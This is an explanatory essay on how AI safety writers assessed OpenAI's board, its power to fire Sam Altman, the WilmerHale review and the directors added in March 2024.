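# How AI safety commentators judged OpenAI's board after Sam Altman's return

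## What happened to OpenAI's board, and who was judging it?

OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its stated mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it added a company that could take investors' money, controlled by the nonprofit's directors. On 17 November 2023 the directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days they agreed to take him back and hand over to a new board of three, only one of whom had been on the old board. The board's job was to put the mission ahead of profit, and writers concerned with AI safety wanted to know whether the new board could still do that against Altman's wishes.

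### The structure in 2023

OpenAI (2019) explained the arrangement in *OpenAI LP*, an announcement by two of its founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Investors and employees could earn a capped return, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The first-round cap was 100 times the money invested, so a $10 million stake could pay out at most $1 billion. Investors and employees also agreed in writing that the company's duty to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of principles, came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests and the mission might conflict.

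So the nonprofit board had no duty to maximise investors' returns. Investors also couldn't vote it out, as shareholders of an ordinary company can, because the directors chose their own colleagues and successors. This gave the board a very strong formal position, but outside directors depend on the chief executive for most of what they know, and he also runs the staff, the contracts and the product launches. The board's main means of control was to dismiss him. That is little use to a director who only wants a launch delayed by a month, and a chief executive who sees a dismissal coming can make it more damaging. Much of the later argument is about the difference between the board's formal power, meaning what its legal documents let it do, and its effective power, meaning what it can do and make last once staff, investors and partners have responded.

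OpenAI replaced this arrangement in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit now controls a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. Investors hold ordinary stock, with no cap on their returns.

### The firing and the return

By November 2023, departures had left OpenAI's board with six directors. Altman, Brockman (the chairman) and Sutskever (the chief scientist) worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Sutskever and the three outsiders voted Altman out. Their statement, *OpenAI announces leadership transition* (OpenAI, 2023), said that he "was not consistently candid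 in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, who left with Altman, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

Microsoft, which had put $13 billion into OpenAI over five years, had no warning of Altman's removal. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. He had feared that staff would leave en masse, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*, and had tried to hire Altman and Brockman before a competitor could. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which drew on Bloomberg. Murati, meanwhile, was working to bring Altman back, and the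 board replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming service Twitch.

The directors now risked controlling a company with almost no employees. Sutskever later testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner, he said, replied that it could be consistent. Sutskever disagreed and changed sides. Late on 21 November, the two sides announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return as chief executive under an interim board of Bret Taylor (chair), Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Altman had asked for a board seat, but the old directors refused, as Confino (2023) noted in *Larry Summers, who more and more thinks 'ChatGPT is coming for the cognitive class'*.

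### Who chose the interim board

Formally, the outgoing directors chose the new board, in a negotiation with Altman that Shear helped along. Text messages from 21 November, which came out at the Musk trial, show that Altman also asked Nadella and two other Microsoft executives, Kevin Scott and Brad Smith, to suggest directors. Nadella objected to two candidates because of their ties to Google and Amazon. By evening Altman had proposed to the group a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive but not a director. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, published the names in the messages that the court had earlier blacked out.

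Smith thought Summers was too risky a choice because he was "so mercurial". Altman called the arrangement "bullshit" but said he would accept it to save the company, and asked whether Microsoft could accept it too. Nadella asked to call Summers that night, and Altman gave him the number. The thread doesn't show who first approached Taylor or Summers about joining the board, though Altman mentions earlier conversations with Summers.

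Musk's lawyers argued that this proved Microsoft had power over a board on which it had no formal role. Nadella replied that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Nadella's suggestions. The texts support a reading between these two. Altman did not get a board of his own choosing, since it included D'Angelo, who had just voted to fire him. But he did discuss the proposed members with Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, before the deal closed, and no one in the thread represented the people who had fired him. When asked in court why he had suggested no one with a safety background, Nadella said he didn't think safety had been the problem.

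The three had business and government experience. Taylor had been co-chief executive of Salesforce and chairman of Twitter. Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, had advised the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an OpenAI investor, since 2011. D'Angelo had his own AI product, Poe. When OpenAI confirmed the new board at the end of November, it added a non-voting observer from Microsoft. Taylor promised a larger board with experience ranging "from technology to safety to policy", changes to the governance structure, and an independent review of Altman's firing, which the law firm WilmerHale took on.

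### Why the old board acted

The directors said almost nothing at the time, which hurt them badly. Toner gave a fuller account on a podcast in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported her saying that Altman had for years withheld information from the board and was "in some cases outright lying" to it, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch on Twitter. She repeated her account of the launch in testimony at the 2026 trial, according to the Daily Journal, a California legal newspaper.

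Altman had also tried that autumn to remove Toner. In October 2023 she had co-written an academic paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its rival Anthropic, and Altman told colleagues that it damaged the company. His attempt to remove her alarmed the other outside directors, probably because without her, Altman and Brockman could outvote D'Angelo and McCauley three to two and fill the empty seats if Sutskever sided with them, as he usually had. Some directors compared notes and concluded that Altman had misrepresented their views to one another. A person close to Altman conceded that he had handled the matter clumsily but denied any manipulation.

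Sutskever's part became clear only in October 2025, when Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath. He testified that he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and had waited for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly" to Altman. He then wrote a 52-page memo at the request of the three outside directors. It opens with the accusation that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. Sutskever sent the memo only to those directors, as a disappearing email, because he feared a leak.

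One weakness of the memo was that most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her stories with the other people in them. One passage accused Altman of lying to Murati about a lawyer's view on whether a new model had to go before the company's internal safety board. Sutskever admitted in 2025 that he did not know whether the model had gone through that review. Murati has since given what appears to be the same story firsthand. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports her testimony that Altman falsely told her the legal team had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. Her evidence carries some weight because she is not a partisan of the old board. She helped reverse the firing, and in June 2026 she still maintained that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart otherwise.

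Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, thought the deposition supported the view he had held since 2023. In *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board* (November 2025), he wrote that the firing was "mostly not a fight over AI safety" but a matter of lying and bad management. He argued that Sutskever and Murati had driven it and that effective altruism (EA) then got the blame. EA is a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members work on AI risk. Toner had said on leaving that the directors did not act out of a wish to slow OpenAI's work (Robison, 2023).

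If Mowshowitz is right, the episode tested whether directors could remove a chief executive they no longer believed, not whether they could stop a dangerous model. They could not make the removal last. For anyone counting on the board as a safety check, this is arguably worse, since directors who cannot insist on honest information will struggle to judge a safety question. Mowshowitz puts more of the blame on how the board carried out the firing. He thinks it would have worked if the people behind it had explained their reasons from the start. On that view, a better-prepared board might have had the effective power this one lacked.

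The word "mostly" in his verdict matters because the complaints about candour and safety partly overlapped. Murati's example concerned a safety review, as did one that Mowshowitz took from a New Yorker investigation in *OpenAI #16* (April 2026). In that example, McCauley learned from an employee, not from Altman, about a "breach" in India, where Microsoft had released an early ChatGPT model before the safety review required by OpenAI's rules was finished. The same investigation quotes Sutskever's conclusion that Altman's conduct "does not create an environment conducive to the creation of a safe AGI".

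### The commentators and their ties

Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional card player, is the most prolific of the writers who followed the board. He considers advanced AI an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. In 2023 he sat on the board of the charity that was fiscal sponsor to Lightcone, which runs the discussion forum LessWrong. He harshly criticizes Altman's honesty, but wrote in November 2025 that he would not swap Altman for a generic replacement.

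Kelsey Piper covered OpenAI as a reporter for Future Perfect, a section of Vox with roots in effective altruism. Vox's parent company, Vox Media, signed a partnership agreement with OpenAI in May 2024, which Vox discloses in its articles about OpenAI. Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous independent writer, collected press leaks about the firing and attached probabilities to his forecasts. Toby Ord is an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism and wrote *The Precipice*, a book on existential risk. Rob Bensinger worked on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superhuman AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods.

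Many of the other judgments come from two forums that have no editorial line: LessWrong, where people discuss rationality and AI risk, and the EA Forum, which the Centre for Effective Altruism runs.

These circles overlapped with the old board. Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder associated with effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who led that funder, joined OpenAI's board in 2017 in connection with a $30 million grant, and he is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. McCauley had been a trustee of the Centre for Effective Altruism's parent charity. These ties may have inclined commentators to side with the directors who lost and to look for bad news about the board that replaced them. But the firing also embarrassed the effective altruism movement, which gave some of its members reason to distance themselves from the decision. In the first weeks, nearly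 everyone relied on the same newspaper leaks, so agreement between two of these writers is weaker evidence than it looks.

They often disagreed. Some forum contributors thought the directors had been reckless to fire Altman without warning and then refuse to say why. Others replied that if a charter collapses the first time anyone enforces it, it never protected anything. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to both forums, criticised effective altruism itself. In a comment of 2 December 2023 on Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023), Dai wrote that the movement seemed to have tried to "play politics" with Altman by lending him money and credibility in exchange for a board seat without good grounds for trusting him, mostly refraining from criticising him, and then springing a surprise attack.

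## Did they think the board could still fire Altman?

In June 2023 Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important." Toby Ord wrote on Twitter that the events of November had "exploded the myth" that Altman's power faced any accountability, and that "we now know the board *can't* fire him". Rob Bensinger replied that the events hadn't shown this, only that OpenAI's staff trusted Altman enough to defy the board when it gave them no good arguments. Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange in a post of 30 November 2023 and sided with Bensinger.

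### What one failed firing could show

Nobody disputed that the old directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, and they used it. Ord argued that they lacked effective power. "It turns out that they couldn't fire him, and that was bad," he told Guest and Meaker (2023) in *Sam Altman’s Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*, an article for Wired. This is hard to argue with as a description of what had happened. His tweet, which says "can't", is closer to a prediction that no later board could fire Altman, whatever evidence it had, and one botched attempt is weak evidence for that.

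Bensinger replied that it was "untested" whether a better explanation would have won the staff over, and concluded only that nobody should revise their view of the board's power by very much. But how much to revise surely depends on where one started, and anyone who had taken Altman's assurance to Bloomberg at face value had reason to revise a lot.

Mowshowitz went further than Bensinger. He blamed the directors' lack of "gravitas" as well as the botched execution, and he predicted "a very different outcome" if Summers, D'Angelo and Taylor investigated and then decided to fire Altman again. He said he very much did not expect them to decide that. Eight days earlier he had been less sure, writing that no one would ever know whether an explanation would have won over enough employees.

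The best evidence for Bensinger's view is that the directors explained so little, even to people they needed. Shear, whom they had appointed, could not get a full explanation from them and threatened to leave if they didn't give one. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that the board had a "red button" but had to justify pressing it or face a revolt by employees, customers and partners. Roon thought the staff could not have acted so unanimously if the board had shown them "even a modicum of respect or good reasoning". One LessWrong commenter guessed that even people loyal to Altman would have needed little evidence to believe he was corrupting the organisation.

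But the staff also had money at stake, and no explanation would have changed that. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Rose Chan Loui, who directs UCLA Law's programme on nonprofits, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that of course the employees wanted Altman back, because "they all have an interest in the for-profit" (*Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*). OpenAI had moved its original nonprofit staff into the company, which left few people to defend the nonprofit.

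Mowshowitz himself had given a reason to doubt that the directors had a persuasive explanation for firing Altman. On 22 November he guessed that they had many small examples of dishonesty by Altman but no single damning one. He wrote that all chief executives manipulate people and withhold information to some degree, and that people who hear ten examples often judge the case by the weakest. If he was right, the new directors would have faced the same difficulty, however distinguished they were.

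Bensinger was right about what the evidence supported. But Ord's version still looks like the safer guide to what the next board could do, because that board would face largely the same employees, holding the same kind of shares, who had now seen that threatening to leave works.

Even a failed firing had some value if it corrected the false impression that the board could supervise Altman. Mowshowitz agreed with Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, that the board was right to "pull the plug on a false signal of supervision". A board that can't supervise the chief executive but doesn't say so reassures people who would otherwise look for another safeguard.

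### Whether Altman already had control

Some LessWrong commenters thought Altman had effective control before anyone voted. One of them, replying to Mowshowitz's post of 22 November, wrote that Altman had more than 90% of the staff ready to quit, a major funder able to rehire many of them at once, access to almost all the existing work, and outside partners whose interests matched his plans. An organisation in that position, the commenter wrote, "needs you more than you need it". The commenter argued that the chief executive has control if the swing director is unwilling to see the organisation destroyed.

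This fits Sutskever well, since he changed sides when OpenAI seemed about to collapse. But it is easier to see in hindsight. Gwern Branwen relayed reports that senior executives had brought the board their own complaints about Altman, so the directors had some reason to expect support from inside the company. He thought this seriously weakened the claim that the board was simply incompetent. If Altman already had complete control, the directors were the people best placed to notice, and they had misread their own executives.

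Mowshowitz drew a more hopeful inference from Altman's return message, which described the leadership team as "clearly ready to run the company without me". He took this to mean that OpenAI would have been fine if everyone had chosen to carry on. One of his readers objected that chief executives say such things about their teams out of politeness, and that nobody else would raise money as well as Altman. The reader is probably right. The board's ability to fire Altman also depended on whether the staff would carry on without him, and they did not choose to.

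The commenters also argued about Toner's remark that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. One thought it followed from OpenAI's Charter, and wrote that telling Toner to keep quiet about it was like telling a fire captain not to mention that trainees may someday have to enter a burning building. Others thought destroying the company would be less heroic than that, and more like blowing up innocent people's homes to stop a fire from spreading. One of them added that if recruits are likely to face that situation, they should hear about it in training.

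The second version of the analogy is less flattering to the board and probably more accurate, because OpenAI's own employees were in the position of the people who stood to lose their homes. They had agreed in writing to put the Charter first, which gave them some warning, but when the time came the agreement did very little to make them do so.

Mowshowitz read Toner's remark narrowly, as a comparison between a destroyed OpenAI and one in which Altman also controlled the board. He took her to think the second might be worse for the mission. He thought the standoff ended in a negotiation because both sides were credibly willing to wreck OpenAI rather than hand over the board. The old directors got Altman and Brockman off the board and kept D'Angelo on it. Ord's "can't" leaves out the bargaining power this threat gave them. But the threat depended on directors who might carry it out, and Toner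 and McCauley, who had held out, were now leaving.

In December 2023, OpenAI introduced safety guidelines that allowed the board to overrule Altman's decisions, including on whether to release an AGI, according to Zeff's Gizmodo article *OpenAI’s New Board Members Are Now the Boss of Sam Altman*. On paper, directors who only wanted to delay a launch could now do so without firing him. If Altman and his staff ignored such an order, however, the board would have to fall back on firing him.

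The *Harvard Law Review* later argued similarly, but more generally, in a chapter on AI companies in *Developments in the Law*, that governance tools at OpenAI and Anthropic have failed to stop a drift towards profit and will continue to fail. Both companies tried to limit shareholders' power but left other stakeholders' power unconstrained. In 2023, OpenAI's staff had no vote on who ran the company, but their threat to leave decided the matter.

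### First verdicts on Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo

If a better board could succeed, a lot depended on who the new directors were. "This is not over," Mowshowitz wrote on 22 November, within hours of the deal, adding that Altman "very much did not get an obviously controlled board". D'Angelo had already voted to fire Altman once. Summers was "a well-known bullet-biter", meaning someone who follows an argument even to unwelcome conclusions, and had some association with effective altruism. Mowshowitz hoped the three directors would pick a larger board that had the experience and standing the old one lacked and could start afresh with staff.

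His readers were less impressed by Summers. One asked what evidence there was for either description. The link to effective altruism was slight. An EA Forum contributor had found only that Summers said in 2017 that he liked it. Another LessWrong commenter saw him as a "power player" who would present whatever politics made him look friendly, and cited his association with Jeffrey Epstein and his comments about sending waste to poor countries. A third said that Summers had a poor record of identifying and removing untrustworthy people, a failing that would matter in a director about to oversee an inquiry into Altman's removal. Both critics said they were relying on his Wikipedia page, but the case in his favour wasn't deeply researched either.

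Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog Astral Codex Ten is widely read by people concerned with AI risk, was also unsure how to classify the board members. On 28 November he wrote that Summers professed belief in effective altruism but "doesn't seem AI-risk-pilled", meaning convinced that AI is a grave danger. D'Angelo, he wrote, had never identified with either cause but had taken the safety side in the fight.

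A week later, in *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023), Alexander offered two theories of the compromise. In the first, each side had received a seat, and D'Angelo would choose two more directors who cared about safety, Taylor two who cared about profit, and Summers two tiebreakers. In the second, Taylor and Summers were just the sort of people who are good at boards, and D'Angelo was there for continuity as the most moderate of the old directors. Users of prediction markets, where people bet on future events, seemed to favour the second theory, since hardly any of the people they thought likely to join the full board were known safety advocates.

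Details that later emerged about how the three were chosen fit the second theory somewhat better, since Altman and Microsoft's executives were discussing whether they could accept particular candidates. Who sits on the board affects its power in practice. A board with two or three safety advocates has someone who will raise an objection early. A board of generally respected people may have more influence with staff and investors if it ever does act, but less reason to act in the first place.

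Alexander set out an optimistic case for the whole affair, which he rated weaker than the pessimistic one. In the optimistic case, Altman might have taken over the board and stripped out the nonprofit element if he hadn't been fired. Instead, the old directors had removed him from the board and started again with a group that would include some safety advocates, or at least "socially-minded nonprofit people". In the pessimistic case, which he called very strong, everything was back to square one, except that the AI companies now resented effective altruists and people who worried about safety. He thought the directors had probably achieved what they set out to do, an "ambiguous business victory" that a large public-relations defeat had hidden.

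By 30 November the new directors had issued statements, and Mowshowitz reviewed them. He said Summers's had "exactly zero content". Taylor's mentioned safety several times, but Mowshowitz guessed that Taylor was new to the subject and didn't know the stakes. He thought Taylor's promise to "enhance the governance structure" could turn out to be just what was needed or a rubber stamp. He was more worried by the wording on the investigation, which he thought raised the chance that the new board would never get, or never share, a true explanation of the firing. This was a worrying sign by his own argument, which held that a second dismissal could succeed if the directors explained it well.

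Mowshowitz also considered who should fill the remaining seats. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had proposed Paul Graham, the investor who had promoted Altman's career. Mowshowitz feared that Graham would be "too steerable by Altman", but would welcome him if Graham counted as one of Altman's allies on the board. He called Shear a great consensus choice. He seems to have expected the full board to have identifiable sides, as in Alexander's first theory.

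### Piper's "power on paper"

Kelsey Piper was more pessimistic about the board. In *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, published by Vox in May 2024, Piper (2024) reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. Those who refused could lose vested equity, likely worth millions of dollars. OpenAI replied that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, and Altman said the next day that the company was changing the documents. Piper recalled Altman's assurance to Bloomberg and added that the board could fire him but "couldn't make the move stick". This is close to Ord's position, but Piper separates the board's legal power to fire Altman from its ability to keep him out. Her reporting also matters for the board because directors who depend on the chief executive for information have good reason to want former employees free to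 talk.

In October, when OpenAI was negotiating to become a more conventional company, Piper's *Inside OpenAI’s multibillion-dollar gambit to become a for-profit company* described the nonprofit's control as "power on paper and none in practice". She argued that a seat on the nonprofit board brought too little access to the company and too little power to change its course. She did not think Altman had planned it this way. She thought the founders had failed to foresee how little corporate law would matter once employees had millions at stake in the next round of fundraising and investors had billions at stake in profits.

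"None in practice" is probably too strong, as Piper's own reporting suggests. Investors had put in more than $6 billion on terms that reportedly let them take it back if OpenAI did not complete its conversion within two years. Piper explained that they did not want a nonprofit board that could fire the chief executive if it thought him too dishonest to handle powerful technology. People don't usually demand such terms to remove a power that doesn't exist. The old directors had failed to keep Altman out, but their attempt had nearly destroyed the company, so investors had reason to fear the board's power.

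Piper also called the directors capable people "handpicked by Altman not to get ideas" or obstruct his control. She gave no evidence in the article that he chose them this way, and the claim is wrong if taken literally about the interim board. Both Altman and the directors who had fired him had something like a veto over its three members.

The claim is harder to settle for the directors who joined in March 2024. The three interim directors formally chose Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation; Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony; and Fidji Simo, chief executive of the grocery-delivery company Instacart. Altman was not on the board when they were chosen, but he rejoined it alongside them. OpenAI's announcement, as Mowshowitz quoted it, emphasised their experience in "leading global organizations and navigating complex regulatory environments". In the LessWrong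 thread *What do we know about the AI knowledge and views*, a commenter suggested a more ordinary explanation than Altman's favour, which was that their biographies marked them as "very legibly the sort of person who sits on boards".

Piper had better support for a weaker claim, that the directors were friendly to Altman. She quoted Chan Loui's remark that "the common understanding is they're friendly to Sam Altman", and that those who tried to slow things down had left. Directors can be friendly to a chief executive who did not choose them, perhaps because they see no reason to repeat a fight in which their predecessors lost their seats. Why they are friendly makes little difference to whether they would fire Altman. Whether they could fire him depends less on who chose them than on whether staff and investors would accept their reasons.

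Because Piper thought the board's control was worth little in practice, she concluded that a very rich foundation devoted to making AI benefit humanity might do more good than a nominal right to command the company. Many critics of OpenAI would disagree. She pointed to Mastercard, which began as a nonprofit collaboration among banks and, when it went public, set up a foundation now worth $47 billion. OpenAI's nonprofit could not legally give its assets away and would have to sell them at a fair price. Those assets included intellectual property, control of the company and all profits above the investors' caps.

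The price was therefore central to her argument. Press reports suggested the nonprofit would get a stake of at least 25%, worth about $37 billion. Experts thought this was much too low, partly because shares that carry control often sell for about 40% more than shares that don't. Mowshowitz, whose analysis she cited, thought a fair deal would leave the nonprofit with most of the shares, worth at least $80 billion, because profits above the caps could be enormous if OpenAI succeeded.

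The same board would have to do the bargaining, so directors who were too weak or too friendly to check Altman would have to hold out against him and Microsoft for tens of billions of dollars. Piper saw this problem and put some of her hope in the law, which lets state attorneys general and the tax authorities object to a bad deal, although one of her experts warned that the law tends to weaken when the sums get that large. Even a rich foundation cannot stop a dangerous launch, so her argument works only if the board could not have stopped one either. She did not treat the outcome as settled, and said that if the nonprofit ended up with a quarter of the company when careful estimates gave it more than half the value, people could fairly call the whole thing a bait and switch.

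## What did they make of the investigation and the directors added in March 2024?

Mowshowitz had predicted in November 2023 that the interim board could make a second dismissal last if it investigated Altman first and then decided against him. On 8 March 2024 the board announced that it had investigated Altman and was keeping him. It declared its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, gave Altman back his board seat and elected three outsiders as directors. Mowshowitz and Gwern both thought the board had not tried very hard to reach any other conclusion.

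### What WilmerHale found

Taylor and Summers oversaw the review as a committee of two. They interviewed several law firms and chose Anjan Sahni and Hallie Levin of WilmerHale, as OpenAI reported in December. D'Angelo, the only interim director who had voted to fire Altman, was not on the committee. This kept him from judging his own decision, but it left the review to two people who had not served on OpenAI's board with Altman before the firing.

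Over three months the firm reviewed more than 30,000 documents and held dozens of interviews with the old directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and other witnesses. OpenAI then published a summary a few paragraphs long. According to the summary, the firing resulted from a breakdown in trust between the old board and Altman, not from worries about safety, the speed of OpenAI's work, its finances or what it had told investors and customers. The summary also stated that the old directors had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman answer their concerns. They had expected the firing to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

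Other findings favoured the old directors. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement, which said Altman was "not consistently candid", had "accurately recounted" their decision and reasons. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion" to dismiss him, although his conduct "did not mandate removal". OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) reports that Taylor, sitting next to Altman on a call with reporters, said the review had also found that the old board acted in good faith.

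Some commentators looked closely at WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not "mandate" his removal. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* (2024), a LessWrong post that is mostly sceptical of Toner, suggests that the word probably means "legally mandate". According to the post, law firms usually report facts and legal conclusions and leave other judgments to the client. A contributor to the EA Forum also thought WilmerHale had chosen the word carefully, and that it "says very little indeed" because boards have so much freedom over whom they employ. Gwern thought one might hope for a chief executive who did better than avoid conduct that requires his removal. He contrasted the wording with a headline saying that the investigation "clears him".

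They are probably right about this. WilmerHale's published findings don't establish whether Altman lied to the directors. The firm found that the old board was allowed to fire him but didn't have to, which left the decision to keep him with Taylor, Summers and their colleagues.

### Whether the review was serious

Mowshowitz titled his section on the review "The Investigation Probably Was Not Real" in *OpenAI: The Board Expands* (March 2024). Gwern called the review "a whitewash from the beginning" in *An OA update* (2024), a LessWrong comment he extended after the results came out. Their case rests partly on documents, partly on anonymous reports and partly on guesses about motive.

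OpenAI published no full report. Toner and McCauley later complained that OpenAI had given few specifics to justify its conclusion and had not shown the report even to its employees. The LessWrong post defends OpenAI. Its author had the impression that companies rarely publish internal investigations and that the summary was about as detailed as usual. The author also found the complaint somewhat ironic, since people had criticised the old directors for explaining too little. This defence would be fair for an ordinary company, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders who could demand to see more, and the public had only the board's word that it was supervising Altman properly.

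A New Yorker investigation in April 2026 made the position look worse. Tech Brew noted its finding that the review never produced a written report. WilmerHale gave its findings orally. Altman told the magazine he believed that every director who joined after his return had received the briefings, but a person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Some board members said doubts about the review's integrity might make another one necessary.

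This undercuts one of the better arguments in the LessWrong post. The post argued that at least five people (Taylor, Summers and the three new directors) had presumably read the report and still thought Altman was the right chief executive. If nobody wrote a report, the new directors heard a briefing at most, and it is disputed whether all of them did. That leaves Taylor and Summers, who ran the review, and perhaps D'Angelo, whose view of the findings is public only through the board's unanimous endorsement.

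The claim about confidentiality has weaker support. One person WilmerHale interviewed told the Washington Post that the firm offered no way to share information confidentially. Gwern wrote that he had been told the same, possibly by the same person. He also pointed out that OpenAI's announcement listed an anonymous whistleblower hotline as a new measure but mentioned no such channel for the review. This omission is weak evidence, because a short summary leaves out many things.

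Mowshowitz inferred from the Post's report that the people in charge were "not so interested in finding wrongdoing". A more innocent explanation is that a law firm works for its client and usually can't promise witnesses that the client won't learn what they say. Still, Taylor and Summers could have arranged an anonymous channel. If they didn't, it probably mattered a lot, because the people who knew most about Altman's conduct either worked for him or, as Piper revealed two months later, risked losing their equity if they criticised the company after leaving.

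The summary says that the committee hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning the November 17, 2023 removal". Gwern inferred from this that the firm had looked only at those events. The summary partly contradicts him, because it also says that the firm evaluated management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, and further issues that it identified itself. Gwern thought that dozens of interviews would barely cover the people directly involved, let alone Altman's plans for a chip venture, his broken promises or the complaints about Brockman. He was also unimpressed by the 30,000 documents, which lawyers can get through quickly with keyword searches.

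Mowshowitz had better grounds for doubting the investigation two years later. By his summary of the New Yorker's account, Altman persuaded Summers and Taylor not to carry out the wider inquiry they had promised into his past conduct. Instead, they concentrated on narrow claims about possible crimes and looked for a way to acquit him. If that is accurate, the review could not have settled the old directors' complaint about a long series of small deceptions, few or none of them criminal.

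Neither writer had direct evidence of motive in March 2024. Mowshowitz thought the summary and the lack of confidentiality showed that the board had wanted the matter "to go away quietly". He conceded that blatant enough evidence would have forced a real investigation. Gwern also convinced him that the review had restrained Altman while it lasted, even if it was mostly fake. Altman could not be sure it was fake until late in the process, because Summers and Taylor would have had good reason to hide a serious inquiry from him. On this view, the board had some effective power over Altman for three months and gave it up when it announced the result.

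### What the new directors brought

OpenAI introduced Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman and Simo mainly through their careers, and nothing in their biographies concerned AI safety. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, had led product development at the biotechnology company Genentech and sat on the board of Pfizer. Seligman, a lawyer who had once represented President Clinton, was a director of three public companies. Simo had run the Facebook app before taking over Instacart.

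Mowshowitz had never mentioned any of the three new directors on his blog. He looked into them briefly, asking his Twitter followers and several language models, and concluded, "It is not good news." As far as he could tell, none of them understood AI technically or had ever expressed a view on existential risk. The November 2023 board had included Sutskever, Brockman and Toner, who could each judge at least some of what Altman told them. Mowshowitz thought no one on the expanded board could act as a "sanity check" on Altman's technical claims or risk assessments, though D'Angelo perhaps came closest. He hoped the board would use its remaining seats to add another technical expert and a strong advocate on existential risk.

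He also saw points in the new directors' favour. They had the standing with outsiders that their predecessors had lacked, and none was known to have strong ties to Altman. Microsoft and the other investors had not received a voting seat. He pointed out that people who have never thought about existential risk often take it seriously once someone raises it, so the directors' silence on the subject didn't mean they would dismiss it. They might also clash with Altman over the social effects of AI, such as bias. He thought that if there were another crisis, Altman could find that he had "unleashed a rather different set of monsters".

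His assessment was sensible given how little information he had, but reputation and technical knowledge matter at different times. A director's reputation is most useful after the board has decided to act, when staff and investors are deciding whether to accept the decision. Technical knowledge matters earlier, since a director who can't tell whether a safety claim is plausible may never see a reason to act. The old board understood enough to distrust Altman but didn't have the standing to remove him. The new directors had more standing, but would depend more heavily on Altman and his staff to know when to use it.

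Other readers also had few facts. When someone on LessWrong asked what anyone knew about the new directors' knowledge of AI and their views on it, nobody could cite a statement by any of them. The commenter who thought they were typical board members suspected that this had little to do with technical sophistication, but called it a guess. Nathan Helm-Burger was milder, and thought they all sounded "competent, charitably inclined, and agentic", meaning likely to take the initiative. He hoped they were also cautious and able to think ahead, but said biographies make this hard to judge. On Twitter, Jaeson Booker, with no more evidence than Helm-Burger, called them "a bunch of corporate shills" who were there to secure business ties and political leverage.

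Contributors to the EA Forum mostly discussed what the appointments meant for the effective altruism movement. One found that none of the three new directors had a significant connection to the movement, although Desmond-Hellmann had said some positive things about it. Another thought OpenAI was now under no obligation to add anyone aligned with the movement, because the arrangement that had accompanied Open Philanthropy's grant did not bind later boards. A third thought that Altman had won and had a very strong grip on OpenAI, but that his reputation had suffered greatly. Contributors expressed little outrage about Altman's own return to the board, which one called a foregone conclusion.

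### Whether Altman had won

Gwern concluded that "Sam Altman has won" before OpenAI announced anything. He started from a New York Times article, published while the review was finishing, which reported that Murati had brought the old board complaints about Altman. Gwern asked who would gain from leaking this. He ruled out Altman's side, which was on bad terms with the Times; the lawyers, who were paid to be discreet; Murati and Sutskever, who had no motive; and Summers and Taylor, who didn't need to leak because they could put whatever they liked into the findings. That left D'Angelo or the former directors, and Gwern reasoned that they would leak to a newspaper only if they had lost the argument internally.

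He expected the review to clear Altman and the board to add some "weak uncommitted token outsiders". He thought loyalists would then gradually replace the other directors until Altman had a majority that could survive one or two defections. He gave probabilities for several of his forecasts.

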